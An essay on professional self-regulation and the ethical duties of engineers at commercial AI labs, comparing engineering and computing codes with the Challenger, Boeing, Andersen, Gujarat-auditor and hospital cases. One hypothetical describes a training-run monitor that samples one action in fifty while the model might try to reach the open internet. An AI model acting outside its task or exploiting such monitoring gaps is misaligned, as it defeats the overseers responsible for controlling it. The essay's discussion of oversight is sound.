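# Professional self-regulation and the ethical duties of engineers in commercial AI labs

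## What engineers owe the public and what they owe their employer

Under professional self-regulation, the members of an occupation set their own standards, control who may practise and discipline those who break the rules. Doctors and lawyers work this way in many countries, and so, in part, do engineers who design bridges, boilers and electrical plant. The usual argument for self-regulation is that outsiders can seldom judge expert work, and people injured by bad work often had no say in hiring the expert.

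Machine learning engineers, who build and train AI models, also do work that outsiders find hard to judge. Many of them work at commercial AI labs, companies that train advanced models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several societies have written codes of ethics that cover these engineers, but membership is voluntary and no society can stop anyone from practising. It is an open question whether a professional norm can bind engineers without that power when they work for firms that compete for revenue.

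### The four parts of self-regulation

Here, a profession is an occupation whose members have expert knowledge and accept duties to people other than those who pay them. To regulate itself, a profession needs a written standard of conduct, control of entry so that people who reject the standard cannot practise, and discipline for members who break it. Its members must also be free to reach technical conclusions that a client or employer dislikes, and to act on them.

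Engineering in the United States has all four, though much of their force comes from the state. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes a standard. State boards control entry by issuing licences, and their national council gives them common examinations and model rules, according to NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022). Under the Iowa Administrative Code (2025), engineering practice is a privilege and not a right, so the state can take it away. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Standards of Professional Conduct* binds all licensees and requires them to report anyone they have reason to believe has broken its rules. Independence rests largely on the engineer's seal. NSPE forbids engineers to seal plans that fall short of applicable standards, and the law requires a seal for many buildings and public works, so an engineer who withholds it can hold up the project.

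The law limits the rules engineers can write for themselves. NSPE once banned its members from competitive bidding. After a Supreme Court decision in 1978, a federal court ordered the society to drop the ban, because antitrust law protects an engineer's right to quote a price. The case is some reason to be suspicious of self-regulation in general, since a profession can write rules to protect its members' income as easily as to protect the public.

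Computing has the written standard but little else. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) can suspend or expel a member who breaks its code. But such penalties usually apply only within the organisation, as the textbook chapter *Responsible Engineering* points out, so an expelled member can go on training models.

### Two duties in one code

NSPE lists six fundamental canons. The first, the paramount clause, requires engineers to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public. The fourth requires them to act for each employer or client "as faithful agents or trustees". This faithful agent duty requires engineers to serve loyally, disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidences. Engineers can usually meet both duties, because employers also want to avoid accidents. The duties conflict when an employer has heard an engineer's warning and decided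 to go ahead.

NSPE requires an engineer whose judgement is overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property" to notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The word "shall" makes this an obligation, but a narrow one. It applies only if the engineer has made a judgement, someone has overruled it, and life or property is in danger. The engineer also has to work out which authority is appropriate. The Illinois Administrative Code makes nearly the same rule law for licensees, but its trigger is somewhat wider because a danger to public "welfare" is enough.

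The NSPE code forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent, except where the law or the code itself authorises or requires it. A later rule in the code, on business affairs and technical processes, has no such exception. Read alone, it would forbid the notice that an overruled engineer must give.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which issues opinions on applying the code to particular cases, has resolved this conflict in favour of the public. In Case 89-7, an engineer had agreed to keep his report on an apartment building confidential. The client told him of electrical and mechanical defects that could injure the occupants. The engineer mentioned the conversation briefly in his report but told no third party. The board found his silence unethical, according to its later opinion *Public Health and Safety*. In an opinion reproduced in TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict*, the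 board also stated the general rule that when another loyalty conflicts with protecting the public, the engineer must treat protecting the public as the higher obligation.

This ranking is newer than the profession. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a forerunner of today's IEEE, adopted a code under which the engineer's "first professional obligation" was to protect the interests of clients or employers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*. In 1950 the institute added a provision requiring engineers to have "due regard" for public safety, a considerably weaker duty than holding it paramount.

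### What the computing societies oblige and what they permit

In its current code, the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, requires them to report any signs of risk that might result in harm (ACM, 2018). In a passage on evaluating systems, which singles out machine learning for extraordinary care, ACM adds that they must report any issue that might result in major risk "to appropriate parties". ACM permits, but does not require, whistleblowing outside the firm, which "may be necessary" if leaders do not act. It also warns that capricious or misguided reports can themselves do harm.

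ACM's code has no faithful agent clause, but it asks members to honour confidentiality except where the information is evidence of a breach of the law, of the organisation's own regulations, or of the code. Even then, members should disclose it only to the appropriate authorities. The exception for the organisation's own regulations could matter a good deal at an AI lab. Several labs have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. If such a policy counts as a regulation of the organisation, ACM's code allows an engineer to take evidence of a breach to an appropriate authority, whether or not the breach is illegal.

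AAAI adopted nearly the same text in January 2019. The main change was replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional", so the text is clearly meant to include research scientists at AI labs.

Members of IEEE, the society for electrical and electronics engineers, agree to hold public safety paramount and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". They must disclose these factors even if nobody has overruled them. But IEEE does not specify who should receive the disclosure. Its code also has no faithful agent clause and no rule on an employer's secrets, so members who have signed a confidentiality agreement get no guidance on how to reconcile the two promises.

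The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which a joint task force with ACM wrote for software engineers in 1999, is the oldest of the computing codes and the one that fits best when an engineer has to sign something off. It tells engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, to disclose any actual or potential danger to "appropriate persons or authorities", and to serve their employer's best interests so far as these are consistent with the public interest. However, nearly every list of duties in it opens with the phrase "shall, as appropriate", so an engineer who would rather not act can decide that acting was not appropriate.

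Only the NSPE code uses "and" between the employer and an outside authority. A software engineer who has told her manager can claim to have met the 1999 code, because it says "or", but under NSPE's rule she would still have to consider whether someone outside the firm needs to know.

### Who works in a lab, and for whom

The technical staff of a commercial AI lab fall roughly into four groups. Research scientists devise training methods and run experiments. Machine learning engineers write and operate the software that trains a model across thousands of chips. Safety staff study how a model might do harm and build safeguards. Evaluators test what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. The titles overlap, and people move between the jobs. Some evaluators work outside the labs, at organisations such as the non-profit METR, but they need a lab's cooperation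 to examine its unreleased models.

A commercial AI lab pays everyone who works there, usually with a salary and some form of equity, and this can affect their independence of judgement. An engineer whose shares gain value from a successful launch has a financial interest in approving it. NSPE and ACM both deal with conflicts of interest largely by telling professionals to disclose them. Disclosure helps when a supplier has been secretly paying the engineer, but it does little when the employer created the conflict and already knows about it.

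The labs have different legal forms. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are part of listed companies, Alphabet and Meta. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interest. OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a non-profit foundation. The legal form may affect how directors decide, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce this balancing duty, and engineers at all of these firms take instructions from managers. NSPE states in a note to its code that the form of the business should not negate or influence an individual's conformance to the code.

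An engineer needs no professional licence to train a model. In California, where several of the labs have their headquarters, the licensing statute covers civil, electrical and mechanical engineering (California, 2009), and training a model is none of these. Even a lab's electrical engineers are mostly exempt. California's *Business and Professions Code section 6747* exempts research and development companies and other industrial corporations, along with their employees, consultants and contract staff, for work connected with the firm's own products, systems or services. Only the provisions on civil engineering still apply to them.

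### One training run, six options

Suppose a machine learning engineer at one of these labs has to approve a training run. Over three weeks, the model will learn to carry out computer tasks by trial and error, using tools that let it run code. Monitoring software is supposed to flag anything the model does outside the task, such as trying to reach the open internet. She finds that the software checks one action in fifty and that nobody reads the alerts at night. Her manager thinks the risk is small and wants to start on Monday.

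She could comply. NSPE tells engineers to approve only documents that conform to applicable standards, which works well for boilers because boiler standards exist. For monitoring a training run, the nearest equivalent may be the lab's own safety framework, which may not specify how many actions to check. ACM's rule on systems with unpredictable risks does not quite apply to her case either, because it requires that such systems be reassessed frequently as they evolve in use or not be deployed, and this model is not yet in use. The clearest obstacle to her signing is the IEEE Computer Society rule that approval requires a well-founded belief in safety. She does not believe the run is safe, so under that rule she should not approve it.

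She could object. All the codes support her in this, and several require it. The ACM and AAAI codes require her to report signs of risk, and ask her to consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before she breaks it. The 1999 code tells her to document significant issues and report them to her employer, and tells managers not to punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. How much this protects her depends on her manager. NSPE's ethics board considered the case of a quality control engineer at a boiler manufacturer who rejected a shipment of valves and switches after his tests showed they were inferior and could be unsafe. His supervisor overruled him, then fired him for insubordination when he took the matter to senior management. The board called the firing unethical, but its verdict did not oblige the company to rehire him.

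The engineer at the lab could refuse to approve the run and make her reasons known. The ACM and AAAI codes make her own ethical judgement "the final guide" in deciding whether to work on an assignment, which gives her broad permission to refuse but does not oblige her to. NSPE goes further and requires engineers to notify the proper authorities and withdraw from a project if an employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards. In Case 65-12, its board held that engineers who believed a product unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it, and recognised that they would probably lose their jobs. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* carries a warning that opinions from before 1980, such as this one, may no longer be valid, though the board has relied on it since. The larger difficulty for the engineer at the lab is that the law does not require her signature, so her manager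 can ask a colleague to approve the run instead.

She could disclose the problem outside the firm, which is where the codes differ most. The NSPE code would require her to notify an appropriate authority if her manager has overruled her and life or property is in danger. Under the ACM and AAAI codes, disclosure only "may be necessary". Much depends on how good her evidence is. The boiler engineer had test results, and the board found him justified in going to a federal agency after his dismissal. In Case 97-13, by contrast, an engineer hired to inspect a bridge's pavement noticed an apparent defect in a wall, near where a police car had gone through it and the officer had died. He told his client, kept the observation in his notes and left it out of his final report when asked to. The board accepted this because he had only looked at the wall and had no evident expertise in structures. In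 its view, he would have overreacted by going to a public authority before learning whether the bridge's owner would act, but it did expect him to follow the matter up.

The lab engineer's case falls between these two. Her one action in fifty is a measurement, but her fear of what the model might do in the other forty-nine is closer to a guess. She could get better evidence by planting forbidden actions in a short trial run and counting how many the monitor misses. If the danger remains doubtful, NSPE's duty to report becomes only a right. In Case 82-5, NSPE considered an engineer at a defence contractor who kept protesting about a subcontractor's cost and delays until management put him on probation. Since he alleged no danger to health or safety, the board held that he had no obligation to continue protesting or to report, only an ethical right to do so as a matter of conscience. It added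 that people who exercise this right may well lose their jobs. The lab engineer would also have to find someone to tell. The boiler engineer could go to a federal agency, but a state engineering board has no authority over an engineer who never needed a licence.

She could resign, but none of the codes explicitly requires it. NSPE's duty to withdraw applies to the project, not the job, so a transfer to another team would satisfy it. The 1999 code comes closest, with an instruction to avoid associations with businesses that conflict with the code, again "as appropriate". Resigning would not free her to disclose confidential information, because NSPE's confidentiality rule covers former as well as present employers.

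Finally, she could act with others, the option on which the codes offer the least guidance. IEEE members agree to support colleagues in following the code and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation, and the 1999 code has a similar line about supporting other engineers. ACM and AAAI mention unions once, in a list of grounds on which members must not discriminate. None of the codes addresses a joint refusal to work, although Case 65-12 concerned a group of engineers. The omission matters because of replaceability, the ease with which a firm can find someone else to do what one engineer refuses to do. Her manager can probably find another engineer to sign within days, but would have a much harder time if everyone qualified to sign had the same objection.

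## How professional norms fared when engineers, auditors and doctors worked for profit

Engineers, auditors and doctors faced the same problem as engineers in AI labs long before those labs existed. Their codes put the public or the patient first, but many worked for companies that stood to lose money if they followed those codes strictly. Their record is mixed, and it depended less on personal conviction than on who chose and paid the expert and whether the work could go ahead without the expert's consent.

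### Whether an employee can be a professional

In *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (2001), the American sociologist Eliot Freidson described three ways to organise work. In a market, customers decide what gets done by choosing what to buy. In a bureaucracy, managers decide by giving orders. Under professionalism, workers with specialised knowledge control their own work. Freidson meant this as an ideal type, a simplified model against which to compare real occupations. On this view, experts need discretion because outsiders who cannot judge the work will often write bad rules for it. He concluded that the attacks on professions in his day threatened their "ethical independence", meaning their ability to resist using their knowledge purely for profit and efficiency, more than their privileges.

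Other sociologists thought employment would destroy this independence. In the 1980s John McKinlay and Joan Arches argued that doctors who took salaries from large organisations would gradually lose control of their work, much as craftsmen had when they moved into factories. Charles Derber refined the claim. He thought employers mostly took away experts' say over the purpose of their work but left them considerable freedom over methods. That seems to fit commercial AI labs, where a research scientist may design her own experiments but have no say in whether the firm releases the model.

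The British sociologist Julia Evetts, in *Professions in Turbulent Times* (2018), distinguishes professionalism "from within", where an occupation uses the idea to win control of its own work, from professionalism "from above", where employers use it to manage their staff. Employees often welcome the employer's version because it promises status and autonomy. But the firm then sets the targets, measures performance and decides which solutions are acceptable, and a "professional" becomes someone who pursues the firm's objectives without close supervision. A lab engineer could easily meet both versions if her professional society's code told her to report signs of risk and her manager told her that professionals stop arguing once the team has decided.

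Evetts writes that there is no established causal link between these changes and a decline in professional values, and she accepts that organisations and professions can sometimes strengthen each other. For instance, large employers have replaced much of their hiring by personal recommendation with formal procedures.

Engineers fit Freidson's model badly, because most never had the independence that doctors feared losing. In *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), Edwin Layton saw American engineers as caught between science and business. Their standing with colleagues came from technical work, but a successful career led into management. By the start of the twentieth century, most worked for corporations. National Academies Press' *Evolution of American Engineering*, which draws on Layton, concludes that individual engineers had little professional self-determination and that their societies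 largely served the industries that employed their members. The electrical engineers' 1912 code fits this conclusion, since it put the duty to the client or employer first.

Some engineers saw no conflict. Mining engineers often spent long periods at one company and helped to manage it, and their "unstinting loyalty to the company" could go together with a strong sense of being professionals, according to a history from the National Academies Press. The revolt in Layton's title was an attempt by reformers such as Morris Cooke to free the engineering societies from corporate influence, and it largely failed. *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies* (Kline, 2008) reports that historians have since revised and extended Layton's account of how engineering became a profession, though his book remains prominent in the field.

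### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, which the company Morton Thiokol made for NASA. NASA had classed the O-rings since 1982 as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the vehicle. Thiokol's engineers had argued against the launch the night before, and they and their managers later described the argument to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

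At about 2:30 in the afternoon, Eastern time, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, heard how cold the night in Florida would be and called the engineers together, among them Roger Boisjoly. They had no data on the seals at such temperatures. Ebeling then rang Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, who obtained a forecast of 22°F overnight and about 26°F at launch time. McDonald told him to bring in Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, because the decision should be made by engineering rather than programme management.

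Thiokol and NASA first spoke at 5:45, and two NASA managers understood Thiokol's position differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay and recommended warning the shuttle programme's manager in Houston. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. He confirmed to the commission that the decision not to take the matter to his superiors was his.

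A longer teleconference started at about 8:45. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rubber, so sealing the joint would be like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F. When he inspected the boosters afterwards, he found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had blown past the primary seal. Lund presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch below 53°F.

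Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, asked Thiokol's programme manager, Joseph Kilminster, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy replied that their data did not change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but added that he would not launch if the contractor objected. At about 10:30 Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for thirty.

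In the room in Utah, Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, said that they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the grease. Both men stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Boisjoly later wrote, in an account published by the Online Ethics Center, that Mason quietly asked the other managers whether anyone else was in favour of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer had spoken in favour of launching. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision, and Kilminster went back on the line and read out a rationale for launching from a notepad.

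The commission asked Lund why he had changed his mind. He said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that this requirement had somehow reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove it, because O-rings had leaked before without the joint failing completely.

### Vaughan's explanation and the simpler story

The obvious reading of the Challenger accident is that managers under pressure overruled engineers who knew better. Boisjoly told the commission that he thought management was under a lot of pressure to launch. The commission found a conflict between engineering data and management judgements, and a failure of communication, because the officials who gave final approval never learned that the engineers had objected. The commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *Power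 to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that people at NASA and Thiokol, engineers included, had gradually come to treat damaged O-rings as normal. After each flight with O-ring damage, they studied the damage, found reasons to think the remaining margin was adequate, and flew again. Each success made the next anomaly easier to accept. She called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the managers broke no rules that night. They applied standards of evidence that everyone on the call shared, and the engineers' case did not meet them.

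Much of the testimony fits her explanation. Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint on the joint six times in a row. Boisjoly's main chart was copied word for word from an earlier presentation in Washington that explained why it was acceptable to keep flying. Asked to quantify his concerns, he said he could not, and that he had been trying since October to get data on how cold rubber behaves. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to contradict him. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he had little evidence beyond his own inspection of the hardware. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials told the commission the engineers' data "didn't hold together". Mason also had a technical argument, that an O-ring had still sealed in tests with about an eighth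 of an inch cut out of it.

Vaughan's explanation accounts for more of the evidence, but it does not clear the managers of blame. Readiness reviews normally required a contractor to show that its hardware was safe. Thiokol's managers let NASA reverse that requirement, then treated their engineers' lack of proof that the launch was unsafe as a reason to launch. Vaughan's explanation is also more worrying for anyone who hopes that codes of ethics will prevent accidents. If the managers had simply been reckless, braver engineers or a stricter code might have helped. But the engineers had spent years helping to justify each flight in good faith, and a duty to report danger has little effect until someone recognises it.

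Boisjoly did not think he had the right to do more. He told the commission that he would never deny management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he had left the room "feeling badly defeated". The paramount clause seems to require more than this, as does NSPE's rule on notifying the client and other authorities. In one sense the client already knew, because NASA managers had heard the original recommendation, but those managers' superiors had not heard it.

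Hardy's remark matters as much as Mason's. Since NASA would not fly against its contractor's advice, Thiokol's engineers had something close to a veto for part of the evening. They lost it because managers could change the company's advice without the engineers' agreement.

### Boeing engineers who approved designs for the regulator

Aviation law gives some company engineers an authority that Boisjoly lacked. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. The agency used to appoint many of these engineers individually and deal with them directly. Under a later scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, it delegated the work to Boeing as a company, and Boeing selected and managed the engineers. They represented the FAA when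 they judged a design, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's final report on its investigation, published in 2020, described an internal survey that Boeing ran in 2016, while the aircraft was going through certification. A sizeable minority of the engineers who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and some worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows that a formal duty to the regulator had not made these engineers feel independent of their employer, but it cannot show that pressure changed any particular approval or caused the crashes.

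Boeing said it had learned from the accidents and had reorganised. Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the people Boeing picks for this work and forbids supervisors to interfere with them. In 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about salaries and furloughs.

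Delegation solved part of the problem seen at Thiokol. Boeing could not simply ignore an engineer who withheld an approval, because an aircraft cannot enter service without the approvals. But it could influence who held the authority to approve and what happened to their careers afterwards.

### Arthur Andersen and the end of self-regulation in auditing

Auditors have an unusually clear conflict of interest. Investors need someone independent to check a company's accounts, but the company chooses and pays that person. By the 1990s American accountants had most of what self-regulation needs: examinations, state licences, a code that required independence, and peer review, in which audit firms inspected one another.

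Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting and other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after it emerged that the company had kept large debts out of its accounts. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner in the group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Andersen took him off Enron matters after the client complained, according to internal memos that congressional investigators released. Weeks after the collapse, another large firm, Deloitte, completed its peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

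Andersen's staff had also destroyed documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. Andersen denied the charge, and in 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions. By then the firm had lost nearly all its business.

Congress ended self-regulation for the auditors of public companies with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A private non-profit corporation now decides who may audit these companies, investigates the auditors and sets fines. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that Congress did not make some larger changes. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress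 did not adopt the idea. The act restricted what else an auditor could sell to a client and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board, but the company being audited still pays the auditor.

### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed these incentives, so they tested one with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's more polluting plants have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. The auditors had strong professional safeguards on paper. Each team needed members with degrees in chemistry, biology, and environmental and chemical engineering. Teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no audit firm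 could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Plants shopped around for lenient auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to a new audit system for two years. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their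 own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their reports differed most from repeat measurements for particulates, fine matter from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported 7% of these readings as over the limit, while 59% of the repeat measurements were over it. Auditors also reported suspiciously many results just under the limit, presumably because these attract less attention than very low ones. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

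Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants that had not chosen or paid them than at plants that had. Their training and certificates were the same at both sets of plants, so the difference had little to do with finding better people.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones had cut their emissions. A few extreme readings at control plants account for part of that difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

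Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as one package, so they could not say how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the bonus. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Some false reporting continued. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors, and two features of the setting probably helped the changes work. The regulator had real power, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. Pollution is also fairly easy to check, since a second engineer can put an instrument in the same chimney ten days later.

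### Ownership rules in medicine and law

Medicine and law have tried to keep commercial owners out altogether. Many American states restrict the "corporate practice of medicine", generally barring companies that doctors do not own from employing doctors to treat patients or interfering with their clinical judgement. Investors often get round this by setting up a management company that takes over the premises, administrative staff and billing for a fee, while a doctor remains the owner of the practice on paper. Many states also allow hospitals to employ doctors, and investors can buy hospitals.

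Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, measured what happened to patients when private equity firms bought hospitals. These firms typically load a hospital with debt when they buy it and sell it within three to seven years, so they need returns quickly. The study covered about 4.8 million hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought with 259 similar ones that they did not, from up to three years before the purchase to three years after.

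Conditions that patients acquired in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4% at the private equity hospitals relative to the comparison group, or 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2). Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that staff place in large veins, rose by 37.7% even though the hospitals placed 16% fewer of them. Infections after surgery doubled, but there were too few operations for a precise comparison.

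Deaths in hospital decreased slightly relative to the comparison group, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. Kannan and colleagues think the purchased hospitals were probably treating lower-risk patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, which would make the rise in infections and patient falls more striking. The hospitals were not a random sample, and something else about them may have changed around the time of the sale. The researchers also matched hospitals by type of ownership, so the result concerns private equity and not for-profit medicine in general.

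Medical Economics' *What happens to patient care after private equity acquires a hospital* quotes a passage suggesting that staffing cuts may explain the harm. It seems unlikely that doctors and nurses abandoned their ethics when the hospital was acquired. A nurse can follow her code and still have too many patients to notice that one is trying to get out of bed. Professional norms govern how individuals use their time and equipment, but the owner decides how much of each they get. Safety staff at an AI lab likewise depend on their employer for colleagues and computing power.

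Later studies of other settings have had mixed results. Jiao (2025) examined 66 private equity purchases of hospitals in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* and found that the hospitals' market share of births among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 12%. This is close to what Freidson feared, since it concerns who benefits from medical knowledge. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* found no significant change in preventable hospital admissions after private equity bought primary care practices. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* found that in Germany, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.24 percentage points, from a baseline of 12.8%, after hospitals changed hands. The acquired hospitals also became more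 likely to operate a cardiac catheterisation laboratory, so new owners may sometimes bring investment that improves care.

Lawyers have a stricter rule. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, forbid non-lawyers to own any part of a law firm or to direct a lawyer's professional judgement. Arizona dropped its ban on outside owners in 2021, and England allowed them earlier. It is hard to tell how much good the ban does, because few American firms operate without it. It also protects lawyers from better-funded competitors, much as the engineers' old ban on competitive bidding protected their fees. AI labs could hardly adopt such a rule, since they need far more capital than a partnership of engineers could raise.

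An in-house lawyer is a closer parallel to an engineer at a lab. Her employer is her only client and can dismiss her, but she holds a personal licence that she can lose if she helps the company commit fraud. Any other lawyer the company asked would run the same risk, so she is harder to replace with someone more agreeable, even though plenty of other lawyers are available.

### Which of these conditions exist in AI labs

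Professional judgement seems to have mattered most where the law required it before work could proceed and the employer could not easily find a more compliant expert. Engineers at AI labs have neither protection. No law requires their signature on a training run, and a colleague who signs in their place does not risk losing a licence. A lab could give named engineers the power to stop a run, which would probably help with everyday disagreements. But management could take that power back, as Thiokol's managers did when they overruled their engineers in the caucus before the Challenger launch.

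Labs are also closer to the old system in Gujarat than to the new one. A lab generally decides which external evaluators may examine an unreleased model, for how long, and what they may see. Evaluators who hope to see the next model have some reason to keep the lab's goodwill, even if the lab doesn't pay them. A public body could assign evaluators to labs and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did with auditors. Nothing in the trial suggests that this requires evaluators of better character, but it does require a regulator that acts on their reports.

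Measurement is a more hopeful area. Boisjoly lost the argument over Challenger partly because he had no numbers, and nobody could repeat the launch to test whether the cold mattered. A lab engineer who doubts a monitoring system can usually get numbers, and a second team can often repeat a test on the same model within days. But she often lacks an agreed limit to compare the results with. Gujarat's auditors worked to a legal maximum for particulates, whereas a lab largely sets its own thresholds in its safety framework. Without a fixed limit, she may end up trying to prove that something will go wrong, as Lund did.

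Engineers at AI labs have one advantage over the engineers at Thiokol, because rival labs badly want to hire them. Evetts observes that powerful professionals have often resisted managerial control. In medicine and law, much of that power comes from licences that limit who can do the work. In AI, it comes from a shortage of skilled people. That gives engineers some leverage for now, but it could fade quickly if more people acquire the skills or if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

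## Codes without enforcement, and proposals to license AI engineers

The codes that cover engineers at AI labs rely almost entirely on persuasion. They could still matter if reading them changed engineers' decisions, but one study that tested this for the ACM code found no effect.

### An experiment on the ACM code

In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave eleven short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. They based seven on questions developers had posted on Stack Exchange, about topics such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. They adapted the other four from an earlier study of business students.

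Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The two groups did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

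The study was small, though. With about fifty professionals in each group and opinion split roughly evenly, a simple calculation suggests that it could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more. The researchers' correction for running many tests raised that minimum further. On one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who did not. This could be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm, or it could be chance, since the students' answers to the same scenario hardly differed.

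Both groups had also heard that their company took ethics seriously, so the experiment tested whether the code added anything to a general appeal to ethics. It used a questionnaire to measure what people said they would do, without pressure from a manager. Given the result, reading the code once probably doesn't have a large effect on people's intentions, but the experiment provides little evidence about a code that colleagues discuss and managers enforce.

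One scenario concerned software that cheats on official tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. None of the nineteen students who later mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had been willing to write the software, while students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about real disasters may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may care more about ethics.

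In a 2018 NC State announcement, Murphy-Hill praised ACM for maintaining a good code but asked what else the profession could do. McNamara and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other occupations. Six studies found that people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two found no effect.

### What medicine has that AI development lacks

When Mittelstadt published *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* in 2019, companies, governments and societies had already issued at least 84 statements of AI ethics. Many had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt argues that these principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

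Doctors share a common aim, the patient's health, and have a legal (fiduciary) duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. For example, a company that buys a hiring tool and an applicant the tool rejects want different things from it, and the developer works for neither.

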